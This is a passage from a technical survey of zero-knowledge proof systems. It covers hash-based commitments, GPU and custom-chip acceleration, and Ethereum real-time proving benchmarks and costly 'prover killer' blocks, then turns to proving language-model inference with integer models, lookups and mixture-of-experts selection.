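Some provers avoid transforms by using a different error-correcting code. Brakedown, by Golovnev, Lee and colleagues, was the first implemented system whose prover does work proportional to the size of the computation, with no logarithmic factor. It works over any large enough field, whereas transforms need a suitable prime. But its proofs grow with the square root of the computation's size. The Reed–Solomon proofs described above grow much more slowly, since doubling a column adds only one hash to each opening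 and one folding step.

Newer codes reduce this tradeoff. *Bolt* (Gurkan, Novakovic and Rothblum, 2026) reports commitments about 20% faster than Brakedown's, with proofs 5 to 15 times shorter.

Comparing provers by speed alone can be misleading because, as Thaler notes, a prover can reach any speed target if nobody limits the length of the proof or the time to check it. An auditor who downloads one proof a day may not mind that Sable's proofs are 135 megabytes, but proof size matters more on Ethereum, where thousands of computers have to receive every proof within seconds.

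Recursion can combine a fast prover with a short final proof, but it adds the work of proving the verifier's computation. In Sable, most of the verifier's work is hashing. Solberg reduced this hashing from 17.8 million BLAKE3 steps to 4.2 million. At 2.8 microseconds per step, proving the equations for these hashes would take about 12 seconds instead of 50, on top of the 92.5 seconds for the main proof. These times leave out the commitments and the rest of the verifier's work, which Sable can't prove yet.

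Recursion also makes a system harder to trust. Each zkVM links its many circuits in its own way, and a mistake in any link could let a false proof through. The Ethereum Foundation therefore asks for a written security argument for the whole structure. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the document that describes it. Thaler raises the more basic concern that security proofs treat a hash function's output as perfectly random. Some known attacks that exploit the difference between this assumption and real hash functions use circuits that resemble recursive ones.

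### The price of zero knowledge

Hiding the data adds little overhead. A verifier that opens 153 rows learns 153 values from each encoded column. If the prover adds 153 random entries to each column before encoding it and then opens only newly computed rows, those values are completely random to the verifier. For a column of a million entries, this padding lengthens it by about 0.015%.

The sumcheck messages also reveal something about the data, so the prover has to hide them too. VEIL, a tool from Succinct, the company that develops SP1, pads the committed data and puts only the short sumcheck messages inside a second, zero-knowledge proof. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that this adds about 3% to proving time. Dalal's team checked VEIL's main theorems by computer and found one error: one protocol hides the data almost perfectly instead of perfectly,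 which makes no difference in practice.

Padding can run out when many proofs open the same commitment, as with a language model's weights. Solberg reports that one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 proofs per batch, the company can produce up to about 16.5 million proofs before it has to commit to its weights again. Sable's commitment has no such limit because it doesn't hide the data it commits to.

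### Resistance to quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography and forge proofs that depend on it. Hash functions have no comparable weakness, although quantum search would make forgery easier. In principle, an attacker could find a lucky set of queries after about 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, but each step would be much slower than on an ordinary computer, and the search would be hard to divide among machines.

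a16z crypto cautions that hash-based proofs are a conservative choice only if the hash function has no simple algebraic structure. Most deployed systems use Poseidon or a similar function, because its algebraic form makes recursion cheap. Rothblum writes that this kind of structure has repeatedly led to attacks. Fast provers for standard hashes could remove the need for such functions. a16z crypto's newest version of Jolt takes another route and bases its commitments on lattice problems, as many of the new quantum-resistant signature and encryption schemes do.

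In 2025, Thaler thought that quantum computers would pose no serious threat for at least five years and that bugs were far more dangerous. He thought developers should use elliptic curves for now if that would produce a fast and correct zkVM sooner. But switching to a quantum-resistant system later won't protect older proofs that people still rely on. If an auditor checks a stored proof in twenty years, its soundness will depend on what computers can do then, unless someone can show that the proof existed before anyone could forge it.

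## Graphics processors, clusters and custom chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to produce a proof. Parallel hardware does more of them at once, which shortens the proving time but leaves the total work the same or slightly larger. Ethereum blocks illustrate both effects, because several teams have published their proving times along with the hardware they used. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the shortest proving times in the table below fell to a quarter or a half of their starting values, while the processor time per block fell by up to a factor of a hundred.

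### What a GPU speeds up

A GPU is slow at any single operation but can do thousands at once. Verma and colleagues timed one modular multiplication of the large numbers used in elliptic-curve proofs at 2,656 cycles on an Nvidia A40 GPU and 402 on a server processor. But the A40 can run 10,752 threads in parallel, while a typical processor can run only about 256. The GPU is therefore faster at stages with many independent calculations, such as the butterflies in one round of a transform, the hashes on one level of a Merkle tree, or the pairs of entries in a large sumcheck round.

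GPUs speed up some stages of proving much more than others. With 2²⁶ inputs, multi-scalar multiplication ran 800 times as fast on the A40 as on a server with two 64-core processors, but transforms ran only 24 times as fast because the software spent more time moving data between the server's memory and the GPU than calculating. If multi-scalar multiplication takes 70% of the proving time without a GPU and transforms take the other 30%, these speedups reduce the total to 0.7/800 + 0.3/24, or about 1.3%, of the original time. The whole prover is then 75 times as fast, and transforms take 93% of the remaining time.

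GPUs designed for AI aren't necessarily better provers, because proof arithmetic runs on the ordinary 32-bit integer units and doesn't use the matrix units that do most of a language model's computation. Verma and colleagues tested eight Nvidia models and found that integer speed per multiprocessor, one of the many identical blocks that make up a GPU, had hardly changed across generations. The L40S has 25% more multiprocessors than the H100 and was 1.5 times as fast as the H100.

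Sumcheck suits a GPU well at first but less so as the table shrinks, because fixed delays then take longer than the arithmetic. Solberg limits these delays by computing the random challenges on the GPU, so the prover doesn't have to return to the main processor after every round. The prover also records the sequence of GPU operations for one layer of the model and replays it for the others.

Fixed delays, such as the time needed to start each calculation, matter more when the arithmetic is fast. In *zkDuel*, Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) ran the same sumcheck calculations on an H100 in CUDA and in Triton, a higher-level programming tool, with numbers of 32 to 256 bits. The CUDA code was typically 3.5 times as fast as the Triton code at 32 bits but only 1.4 times as fast at 256 bits. Much of the difference came from start-up delays and from a wasteful way of adding up the results.

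Narang and colleagues also reduced the amount of computation. A prover that needs the values of a straight line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 can get each new value by adding the same difference to the previous one, with no multiplication. This made the 256-bit evaluations 1.55 to 1.75 times as fast.

Some work can't easily be divided. Gunton and Hagopian point out that a zkVM's emulator uses a single thread, no matter how many GPUs are available to process the trace it produces.

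### FPGAs and custom chips

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory. *FASTAR* (2026) describes one for FRI, the commitment scheme in many hash-based provers, and reports that FRI often takes more than 70% of the proving time. If FRI takes 70% of the time, an infinitely fast FRI chip would make the whole prover only 3.3 times as fast.

A custom chip can go further, since its designers can fit the circuits and memory to every stage of one prover. Xia and colleagues list designs for elliptic-curve provers, hash-based provers and, more recently, sumcheck. But the commitments, equations and number sizes that provers use have all changed within a few years, so a chip may be obsolete before it ships. Xia and colleagues therefore see more promise in programmable designs and in chips that providers already own. One project, MORPH, rewrites large modular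 multiplications as many small matrix products, which Google's AI chips compute very quickly. It was faster than a GPU on transforms and about as fast on multi-scalar multiplication.

Vendors promise much larger gains. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) cites an internal estimate that one dedicated unit could replace about 50 GPUs. That estimate has yet to be confirmed in production, and the real-time Ethereum results below all come from consumer graphics cards.

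### Ethereum's real-time target

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Validators, the computers that vote on each block, can check a proof instead of re-executing the block only if the proof arrives in time. Gold (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, set out what the Ethereum Foundation means by real-time proving:

- a proof within 10 seconds for at least 99% of blocks
- hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts
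- 128 bits of security, or 100 bits in the first months
- open-source software and proofs of at most 300 kilobytes

The time limit leaves about 1.5 seconds for data to spread through the network. The power limit is roughly what a house can supply. The Foundation wants some people to be able to prove blocks at home, as a safeguard in case large operators refuse to include certain transactions.

The first real-time results used far more hardware. According to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube*, the company's zkVM proved 93% of blocks in under 12 seconds in May 2025, averaging 10.3 seconds. Timing started once the prover had the block and the required account data. BlockEden.xyz puts the cluster at 200 RTX 4090 cards, while Four Pillars counts 160 and values the cluster at about $256,000.

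That autumn, Brevis, another zkVM developer, reported real-time proofs for almost all blocks with 64 of the newer RTX 5090 cards, according to FXStreet's *Pico Prism proves 99.6% of ETH blocks in real time* (2025). *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that Succinct then used only 16 cards to prove 99.7% of blocks in less than 12 seconds, but only 95.4% in less than 10. This version therefore still missed the Foundation's target.

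Ethproofs (2025), the Foundation team that publishes proving times, reported that four teams had met the time, cost and power limits by December 2025. On a single GPU, the time per block had fallen from 16 minutes to under a minute for most teams. Kadianakis gives a larger drop, from 16 minutes to 16 seconds. Because the starting time matches the single-GPU figure, the larger drop may reflect more hardware as well as faster software.

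The cost figures are harder to reconcile. Ethproofs reports a fall from $1.69 to under a cent per proof, which is more than 169-fold, but the same review also gives a 15-fold drop. Kadianakis gives a 45-fold drop. Ethproofs says its cost figures depend on outdated cloud prices, and it plans to report energy per proof instead.

### Shorter waits and less work

The latest published results come from OpenVM. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) and *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) give average proving times over 7,200 blocks. Both are announcements by the developer, although Ethproofs shows the 16-GPU cluster running live. Multiplying the average time by the number of GPUs gives the machine time per block.

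| Date and zkVM | GPUs | Average wait | GPU-seconds per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 | 10.3 s | 2,060 |
| April 2026, OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 RTX 5090 | 4.4 s | 70 |
| July 2026, OpenVM 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090 | 3.9 s | 62 |
| July 2026, OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 RTX 5090 | 2.4 s | 38 |
| July 2026, OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 5.0 s | 20 |

From the first row to the last, the wait halves and the machine time falls by a factor of about 100. If the first cluster had 160 cards, the factor is about 80. Newer cards account for part of the drop in machine time, but most of it must come from better software.

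The last two rows use the same software, so they show the effect of parallel hardware alone. Four times as many GPUs cut the wait by only about half and nearly double the machine time. If part of each proof takes a fixed time and the rest divides evenly among the GPUs, the two results imply a fixed part of 1.5 seconds and 13.9 GPU-seconds of divisible work. On 16 GPUs, the cards would then be busy only 36% of the time, and adding more GPUs could not bring the average below 1.5 seconds.

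Emulation is probably a large part of that fixed time. Sun attributes most of OpenVM 2.1's gain over 2.0 to a faster emulator, which translates the program into C and compiles it for the host processor.

The four-GPU system proves 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds, which meets the Foundation's time limit. It has 100 bits of proven security, enough for the first months but not for the long-term target, and its developer advises against using the preview version in production. The deadline is also tightening, and Ethproofs now wants 99% of proofs within 8 seconds. CryptoSlate reports that Ethereum's current rules leave one to two seconds for proving, and that a planned change to how blocks are built would extend this to between six and nine. The 16-GPU system, which proves 99% of blocks within 3.7 seconds, would fit into the longer window but not the current one.

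Validators often execute a block in less than 100 milliseconds, according to *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* (Neuder, 2026). Against a baseline of 100 milliseconds, the 16-GPU cluster's overhead is 24 times in waiting time (2.4 seconds) and 384 times in machine time (38 GPU-seconds). With four GPUs, the overhead rises to 50 times in waiting time but falls to 200 times in machine time. All four figures would be higher for blocks that execute faster than the baseline.

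These ratios understate the prover's overhead because they count a second on a GPU the same as a second on a validator's processor. Ethproofs estimates energy by multiplying the number of GPUs by their rated power and the proving time. An RTX 5090 is rated at 575 watts, so the four-GPU proof uses about 11,500 joules. If a validator's machine draws 100 watts, it uses 10 joules to execute the block, so proving takes about 1,150 times as much energy as execution.

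The prover's program also does work that an ordinary validator avoids. Hagopian (2025), in *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum*, explains that a validator reads account balances from its own disk and trusts them. The program inside the zkVM gets this data from outside and has to check it against a hash of Ethereum's state.

### Blocks that take far longer to prove

Ethereum limits the work in a block by assigning each operation an amount of gas and capping the block's total, which was 60 million gas in January 2026. The amounts are based on the work an ordinary computer does to run an operation and do not account for the work of proving it. Developers use the term "prover killer" for a transaction or block that exploits this gap with operations that use little gas but take a lot of work to prove.

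Some ordinary blocks already have this problem. *The Hunt* identified 228 blocks that took unusually long to prove and matched each with a block that used a similar amount of gas and was proved by the same prover at about the same time. The slow blocks typically took two to four times as long. They used much more of their gas on cryptographic operations and modular arithmetic, including 5.6 times as much on an operation that checks a polynomial commitment.

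An attacker can make a block take much longer to prove than an ordinary one. Chaliasos and colleagues filled blocks of about 35 million gas with one kind of operation and proved them with SP1 on a single A100 GPU. An ordinary block took about 320 seconds. The fees in the table are what a rollup would collect at typical prices.

| Main operation | Proving time | Proving cost | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
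| Elliptic-curve multiplication | 199 s | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| SHA-256 | 1,501 s | $2.11 | $0.80 |
| Signature recovery | 1,729 s | $2.43 | $0.75 |
| Elliptic-curve pairing | 3,966 s | $5.58 | $0.80 |
| Modular exponentiation | about 30,600 s (estimate) | $43.06 | $0.80 |

The 94-fold delay that Chaliasos and colleagues report comes from the last row. The prover crashed after 10,266 seconds, and they estimated the remaining time from the number of processor cycles. This estimate is rough, because the other attacks took between 0.7 and 2.6 seconds per million cycles. At those rates, the exponentiation block would have taken between 5 and 20 hours. The longest completed proof, for elliptic-curve pairings, took about 12 times as long as the proof of an ordinary block.

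Oshitani's *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* isolates the proving time of a single operation by comparing blocks that differ only in how often they use it. On four RTX 4090 GPUs, SP1 took 3.78 microseconds per unit of gas spent on addition. At that rate, 60 million gas of additions would take almost four minutes to prove. Ordinary blocks are much faster to prove because they spend much of their gas on storage and data, which use a lot of gas but need little proving.

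More GPUs would shorten these delays, but some blocks can't be proved on any hardware because many zkVMs have fixed limits on the length of a program, its memory or its input. In tests for the Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving (Part 2)* (2026), some zkVMs hit these limits with blocks of only 10 million gas.

The simplest remedy is to charge more gas for operations that are hard to prove. To prove 60 million gas in 8 seconds, a prover must handle 7.5 million gas per second. In the Foundation's example, the prover handles only 2 million gas per second on a block full of modular multiplications, so the gas charged for each one would have to rise by a factor of 3.75. *EIP-7667* proposes such an increase for hash functions.

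Setting the right price is difficult because different zkVMs are slow at different operations. Oshitani found that, per unit of gas, RISC Zero took about 12 times as long as SP1 to prove Keccak hashes but only a tenth as long to prove SHA-256. A price high enough for the slowest prover overcharges users when a faster one generates the proof.

Chaliasos and colleagues prefer a separate fee for proving, which would rise when demand exceeds a target, without changing other prices. Oshitani suggests a second limit on each block, in units of "ZK gas" that reflect measured proving times. Two rollups already charge for proving in some form. ZKsync Era sets its own prices for operations, which can break programs written for Ethereum's prices. Polygon zkEVM charges for the actual proving work afterwards, so users don't know the fee in advance.

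The companies that assemble blocks could also leave out transactions that are hard to prove. But to prevent censorship, Ethereum developers are considering a rule called FOCIL that would force these companies to include transactions from lists drawn up by validators. This would take away the easiest defence against prover killers. The Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving (Part 1)* (2025) estimates that a single list could force 680 million gas into a block if nothing else limited its size.

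### Thousands of verifiers

A high overhead can be worthwhile on Ethereum because thousands of computers would otherwise repeat the same work. Proving is also cheap in absolute terms. Sun reports a cost of one cent per block in April 2026, or $72 a day for Ethereum's 7,200 daily blocks. This implies a price of about 50 cents per GPU-hour. At the $2.50 that Solberg assumes for a professional card, proving would cost about five cents per block. Both amounts are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to Kadianakis, the network secures.

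With today's blocks, however, proofs would save validators no time. Neuder says checking a proof takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, about as long as executing the block or longer. The Foundation also wants validators to check perhaps three proofs from different zkVMs, in case one has a bug. On the slowest connection that Ethereum supports, downloading three proofs takes about 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the block.

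Proofs become useful when blocks get larger, because execution time grows with the block and the time to check a proof hardly does. The download also grows, so Neuder argues that validators should download only random samples of the block, which is enough to establish that the full data is available. The next table assumes that checking three proofs always takes 0.3 seconds and leaves out the time for sampling.

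| Block size | Download and re-execute | Download block and check proofs | Sample block and check proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 times larger | 2 s | 2.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 100 times larger | 20 s | 11.1 s | 1.1 s |

The total energy saving is less impressive. For a block ten times larger, three proofs would take about 345,000 joules if proving scaled in proportion. Each validator would save 0.7 seconds of computing, or 70 joules at 100 watts, so proofs would save energy overall only with more than about 4,900 validating machines. The stronger argument for proofs is that they let Ethereum process more transactions without requiring every validator to buy a faster computer. Validators that check proofs also need not store Ethereum's full state, as Hagopian notes.

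The prover would still need much more hardware. If proving one of today's blocks takes 20 GPU-seconds, proving a block 100 times larger would take about 2,000. Finishing within 10 seconds would require at least 200 cards drawing up to 115 kilowatts, more than eleven times the Foundation's limit for proving at home.

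## Putting a language model into a form that can be proved

Proving a language model's computation takes less work, relative to running it, than proving an Ethereum block does. A block's program branches and reads memory in ways that depend on its input, so a zkVM has to prove which instruction ran at every step. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, performs the same operations in the same order whatever the text. Nearly all of its arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices, and a prover can show that a matrix product is correct with far less work than the multiplication takes. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the small steps between the matrix multiplications.

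### Proving a matrix product

In Freivalds' check, the verifier has to read all three matrices. Thaler described a sumcheck version in 2013 that leaves this reading to the prover. Let A and B be n × n matrices and C the product that the prover claims. Once the prover has fixed all three, the verifier picks a random weight uᵢ for each row of C and vⱼ for each column. Multiplying every entry Cᵢⱼ by uᵢvⱼ and adding up the results reduces C to a single number c. If C = AB, then

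c = Σᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼ Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ uᵢAᵢₖ)(Σⱼ Bₖⱼvⱼ) = Σₖ aₖbₖ,

where a is the weighted sum of A's rows and b is the weighted sum of B's columns. A claim about n² entries, each of them a sum of n products, has become a claim about one sum of n products. Sumcheck then halves a and b in each round until one number from each is left. The verifier compares these numbers with the commitments to A and B. If A is the output of an earlier layer, its number becomes the next claim to prove, and the verifier works back through the model in this way.

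The verifier sends log₂ n random numbers for the rows and as many for the columns, instead of 2n separate weights. The weight of row i is a product with one factor for each binary digit of i. The factor is r if the digit is 1 and 1 − r if it is 0, where r is the random number for that digit. For n = 4,096, this takes 24 random numbers. A wrong C gives the right c with probability at most 24/|F|, and the twelve rounds of sumcheck add at most another 24/|F|. In an extension field of 2^124 elements, the total error probability is at most about 2^-118.

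Multiplying two matrices of this size takes n³, or 69 billion, multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). The proof takes n² multiply-adds to compute each of a, b and c, plus a few multiples of n for the sumcheck. That is about 50 million, or one for every 1,365 in the product. Doubling n makes the product take eight times as much work but the proof only four times, so the proof adds proportionally less work for larger matrices. A zkVM would need at least two instructions for each multiply-add and would record at least 50 values for each instruction, or nearly seven trillion values in all.

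The count of 50 million leaves out several kinds of work. The weights come from the extension field, so each extra multiplication takes about four small ones. The product can use a GPU's matrix units but the proof can't, so the advantage in time is much smaller than a factor of 1,365. The prover also has to encode and hash any matrix it commits to.

The advantage also depends on the shape of the matrices. Multiplying the data for m tokens by an n × n weight matrix takes mn² multiply-adds, while computing a and b takes mn + n². With 4,096 tokens, computing a and b adds very little work. With a single token, computing b alone takes as much arithmetic as the product. Provers therefore wait until the model has finished its answer and then run the prompt and the answer through it together, as in prefill. Every position in this pass predicts the next token, and the proof shows that the predictions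 match the text. Solberg's Sable does this. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies a finished output, because a circuit that reproduced the generation step by step would either grow with the square of the text's length or need computationally heavy memory checks.

### From floating point to integers

The derivation assumes exact arithmetic, but language models normally run in floating point, which keeps only a few significant digits and rounds after each operation. A proof must refer to one definite result, but with rounding, the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually add in 32-bit precision, where the errors are smaller, but the order still matters, and it can change with the kernel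 (the GPU routine that does the calculation) and the number of requests in the batch. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change the choice, and every later token may then change too.

Fixing the order of the additions would make the result definite, but proving it would be slow. Each of the 69 billion additions in the example could involve rounding, and the prover would have to justify every rounding separately. This would eliminate the advantage of the matrix-product protocol.

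Provers such as Sable and FlashProve therefore use an integer model, a version of the network that uses only exact integer arithmetic. Sable's conversion program scales each column of weights by a power of two and rounds the entries to whole numbers between −127 and 127. The integer model does the same with each row of inputs while it runs. The scale stays the same within a sum, so adding the terms in any order gives the same exact integer. The model rounds only once, at the end of each sum, which reduces the number of roundings in the example from 69 billion to 16.8 million.

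The integer model also fixes every other choice that could affect the answer. It takes the values of functions such as the exponential from published tables. If two tokens tie, it picks the one with the lower number. When it picks tokens at random, it uses a seed that depends on a number from the client, so the provider can't simply choose a convenient seed.

The provider has to serve this integer model as well as prove it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, warns that an ordinary floating-point engine drifts from the integer model on long texts and when candidate outputs are nearly tied, and an honest provider then cannot produce a valid proof. Whether a proof exists also depends on hidden values inside the model, so each missing proof reveals a little about them. Song instead checks floating-point results within a tolerance.

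Solberg's engine, which serves an integer model, generates text about as fast as a production engine running in 8-bit floating point when it handles one request. With 32 requests at once, it is only 79% as fast, and it takes 2.7 times as long to read 32 prompts. Sable's integer model is undefined when certain intermediate values become too large, and the prover then has to abort. Solberg tested for this on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and on 160 sequences meant to provoke it, such as one token repeated 4,096 times, and found no failures.

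### Softmax, rounding and other non-linear steps

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Between the matrix products in these parts are steps that no short equation over a finite field can express:

- Normalization divides the numbers for each token by their typical size.
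- Softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
- The activation function in the MLP, called SiLU in these models, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.
- Rounding brings each result back to a small number of bits.

Sable proves all of them with lookups in one table of 67 million rows. Rounding is the most common. Suppose a matrix product gives the sum 1,003, and the model has to divide it by 16 and round to the nearest whole number. The quotient is about 62.7, so the result c should be 63. The prover commits to c and uses a lookup to show that 1,003 + 8 − 16c lies between 0 and 15. The expression equals 3 for c = 63, but 19 for c = 62 and −13 for c = 64, so both of those values fail.

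Softmax takes more steps. Attention gives each earlier token a score s, and the token's softmax weight is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all those tokens. The integer model finds the highest score and subtracts each score from it to get a difference d. It looks up exp(−d) in a table that stores the values as whole numbers from 0 to 1,024, then adds up these exponentials and divides each one by the total, using a table of reciprocals. A dishonest prover could give a false highest score. If the value is too low, some difference is negative, and the exponential table has no row for it. To rule out a value that is too high, the prover has to name a token that has that score.

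For a text of 4,096 tokens, Sable's proof of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups. The model does about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds on the same text, or roughly 1,200 for each lookup. Adding up the lookups in Solberg's circuit step by step gives a total within 0.2% of the reported number.

| Part of a layer | Lookups per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: activation function and rounding | 165,888 | 40% |
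| Normalization, attention output and adding results to the layer's input | 133,120 | 32% |
| Softmax exponentials | 84,480 | 21% |
| Preparing the inputs to attention | 26,624 | 6% |

These lookups take much more work than the proofs of the matrix products. For the matrix products, computing the weighted sums for all the weight matrices and their inputs takes about 44 billion multiplications of a small number by an extension-field element, or about 175 billion small multiplications. The lookup argument adds up one fraction per lookup, which takes about two multiplications of extension-field elements each time, or some 3.5 trillion small multiplications in all, 20 times as many. The prover must also prove that it added the fractions correctly. It must commit to about 83 billion values as well, mostly results of roundings and lookups.

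Other prover developers have focused on the same problem. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses separate methods for linear and non-linear layers, and reduces the work on the non-linear ones with a technique called constraint fusion. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that non-linear steps and the conversion of real numbers to field elements add computation, increase memory use and reduce precision.

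### Keeping sums from wrapping around

The rounding check above has a loophole because the prover works modulo p, which is 2,130,706,433 in Sable. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that c is 133,169,215 instead of 63. Then 16c equals p + 1,007, which is the same as 1,007 in the field, so 1,003 + 8 − 16c equals 4. The lookup accepts this because 4 lies between 0 and 15. Sable therefore needs another lookup to show that c itself is small, which doubles the lookups for a simple rounding.

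Bounds like this are easy to miss. Some roundings in the model multiply by a power of two instead of dividing. Before Solberg added a bound on the inputs to these roundings, a random search found false results that satisfied the equations. Solberg also tested a forgery that would exploit a missing bound in the normalization step of Qwen3's attention. The forgery changed every token a small test model generated, and only the corrected equations reject it.

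The size of the prime also affects the integer model. In attention, each softmax weight can reach 1,024 and multiplies a number of up to 127. Over 16,384 tokens, the sum could reach p − 1, and a longer text could take it past p. Sable therefore adds up blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block separately, which needs more lookups for longer texts. FlashProve uses the 64-bit Goldilocks field, which leaves far more room for large sums but doubles the space each value takes.

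### What the integer model costs in accuracy

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the original 16-bit versions and with an ordinary 8-bit floating-point conversion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Every figure in the table compares a converted model with its 16-bit original.

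| Model | Version | Perplexity | Same most likely token | MMLU, points | GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Integer | +8.3% | 86.3% | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8-bit floating point | +0.7% | 95.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Integer | +6.6% | 82.4% | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8-bit floating point | +0.5% | 94.8% | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Integer | +1.9% | 88.7% | −1.6 | −1.4 |
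| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8-bit floating point | +0.3% | 95.9% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's most likely token differs from the 16-bit original's at 13.7% of positions. Many of these changes do no harm, since the integer model still predicts the text's next token 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the original. But a provider can't answer with the 16-bit model and prove the answer later with the integer one, because the two outputs would differ too often. If the differences were independent, ten tokens in a row would all match only 23% of the time.

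Much of the loss comes from a few steps, which vary from model to model. In attention, a score is the product of a query from one token and a key from another. Storing queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that the extra bits would add 30% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. The same change would remove the whole gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B but only about a fifth of it for Qwen3-32B, which loses more precision inside its MLP. A more precise softmax doesn't help any of the three.

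Some lost accuracy can be recovered without making the proofs larger or adding work. For the two Qwen3 models, Solberg did this by dividing the available precision better between queries and keys. The change removed 23% of the perplexity gap for the 32-billion-parameter model and 53% for the other, and raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

Benchmark scores can also fall for reasons other than bad arithmetic. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Answers in that style were correct less often in both versions, and Solberg attributes most of the drop in score to the change in style.

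There is less evidence for other provers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's most likely token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These rates are lower than Sable's, but they come from a different model, and FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

### Mixtures of experts

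Many large models replace the MLP in each layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and selects eight for each token, so it uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights per token. The commitment covers all the weights, but the prover has to prove only the selected experts' calculations.

The proof also has to show that the model selected the right experts, since a dishonest prover could otherwise pick whichever experts gave the answer it wanted. The model scores every expert for each token and takes the eight highest. In Sable's proof, the prover marks each expert as selected or not and names the lowest-scoring expert among the selected. It then shows that it marked exactly eight experts, that each of them scored at least as high as the named one, and that none of the others scored higher. Ties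 go to the expert with the lower number.

Skipping the unused experts in a mixture-of-experts model reduces proving time less than it reduces computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B does about a tenth as many multiply-adds per token as the dense Qwen3-32B, but its proof has a third as many lookups and takes 70% as long. Its layers are narrower, so it rounds after shorter sums and needs one lookup for about every 310 multiply-adds. The work for attention and for committing to the full set of weights also doesn't shrink when fewer experts are active. Batching spreads the work on the weights over more text, and a proof of four sequences takes 2.15 times as long as a proof of one.

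Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves inference for a much larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Maverick. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the prover's work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters active for each token rather than all 400 billion. Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter and token on Qwen3-30B-A3B as FlashProve does on Maverick. Part of the difference comes from text length, because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and attention is a small part of the work at that length.

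### Long contexts

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. The prover doesn't have to commit to the scores, because they come from a matrix product, but each score needs a softmax lookup, and the prover has to commit to the result. In Qwen2.5-32B, attention does 256 multiply-adds per lookup and the rest of the model does about 1,500, so attention needs about six times as many lookups for the same amount of arithmetic.

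Softmax accounts for 21% of the lookups with 4,096 tokens and 48% with 16,384 tokens, and the number of lookups per token rises from 26 million to 44 million. Proving one text of 16,384 tokens takes 1.57 times as long as proving four texts of 4,096 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same.

At 131,072 tokens, the same count gives about 209 million lookups per token, eight times as many as at 4,096, while the model's own multiply-adds per token would only slightly more than double. Sable can't prove texts that long. In a test with 32,000 tokens, it ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte GPU while building its first trace. Some newer models limit most of their attention layers to a window of recent tokens, which Solberg expects to remove most of the softmax lookups.

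## Measured cost of proving language model inference

Published proving times for language models are hard to compare because a proof may cover anything from the prediction of a single token to an entire reply. This section therefore gives the model, the hardware and the number of tokens for each figure, along with what the proof establishes about those tokens.

The first provers for language models turned the network into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) reports that one of them, a 2024 compiler called ZKML, took about an hour on an ordinary processor at the scale of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). A later compiler by Chen and colleagues handled LLaMA-2-7B but took 2,646 seconds per token, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which proposes checking a model's output by rerunning it.

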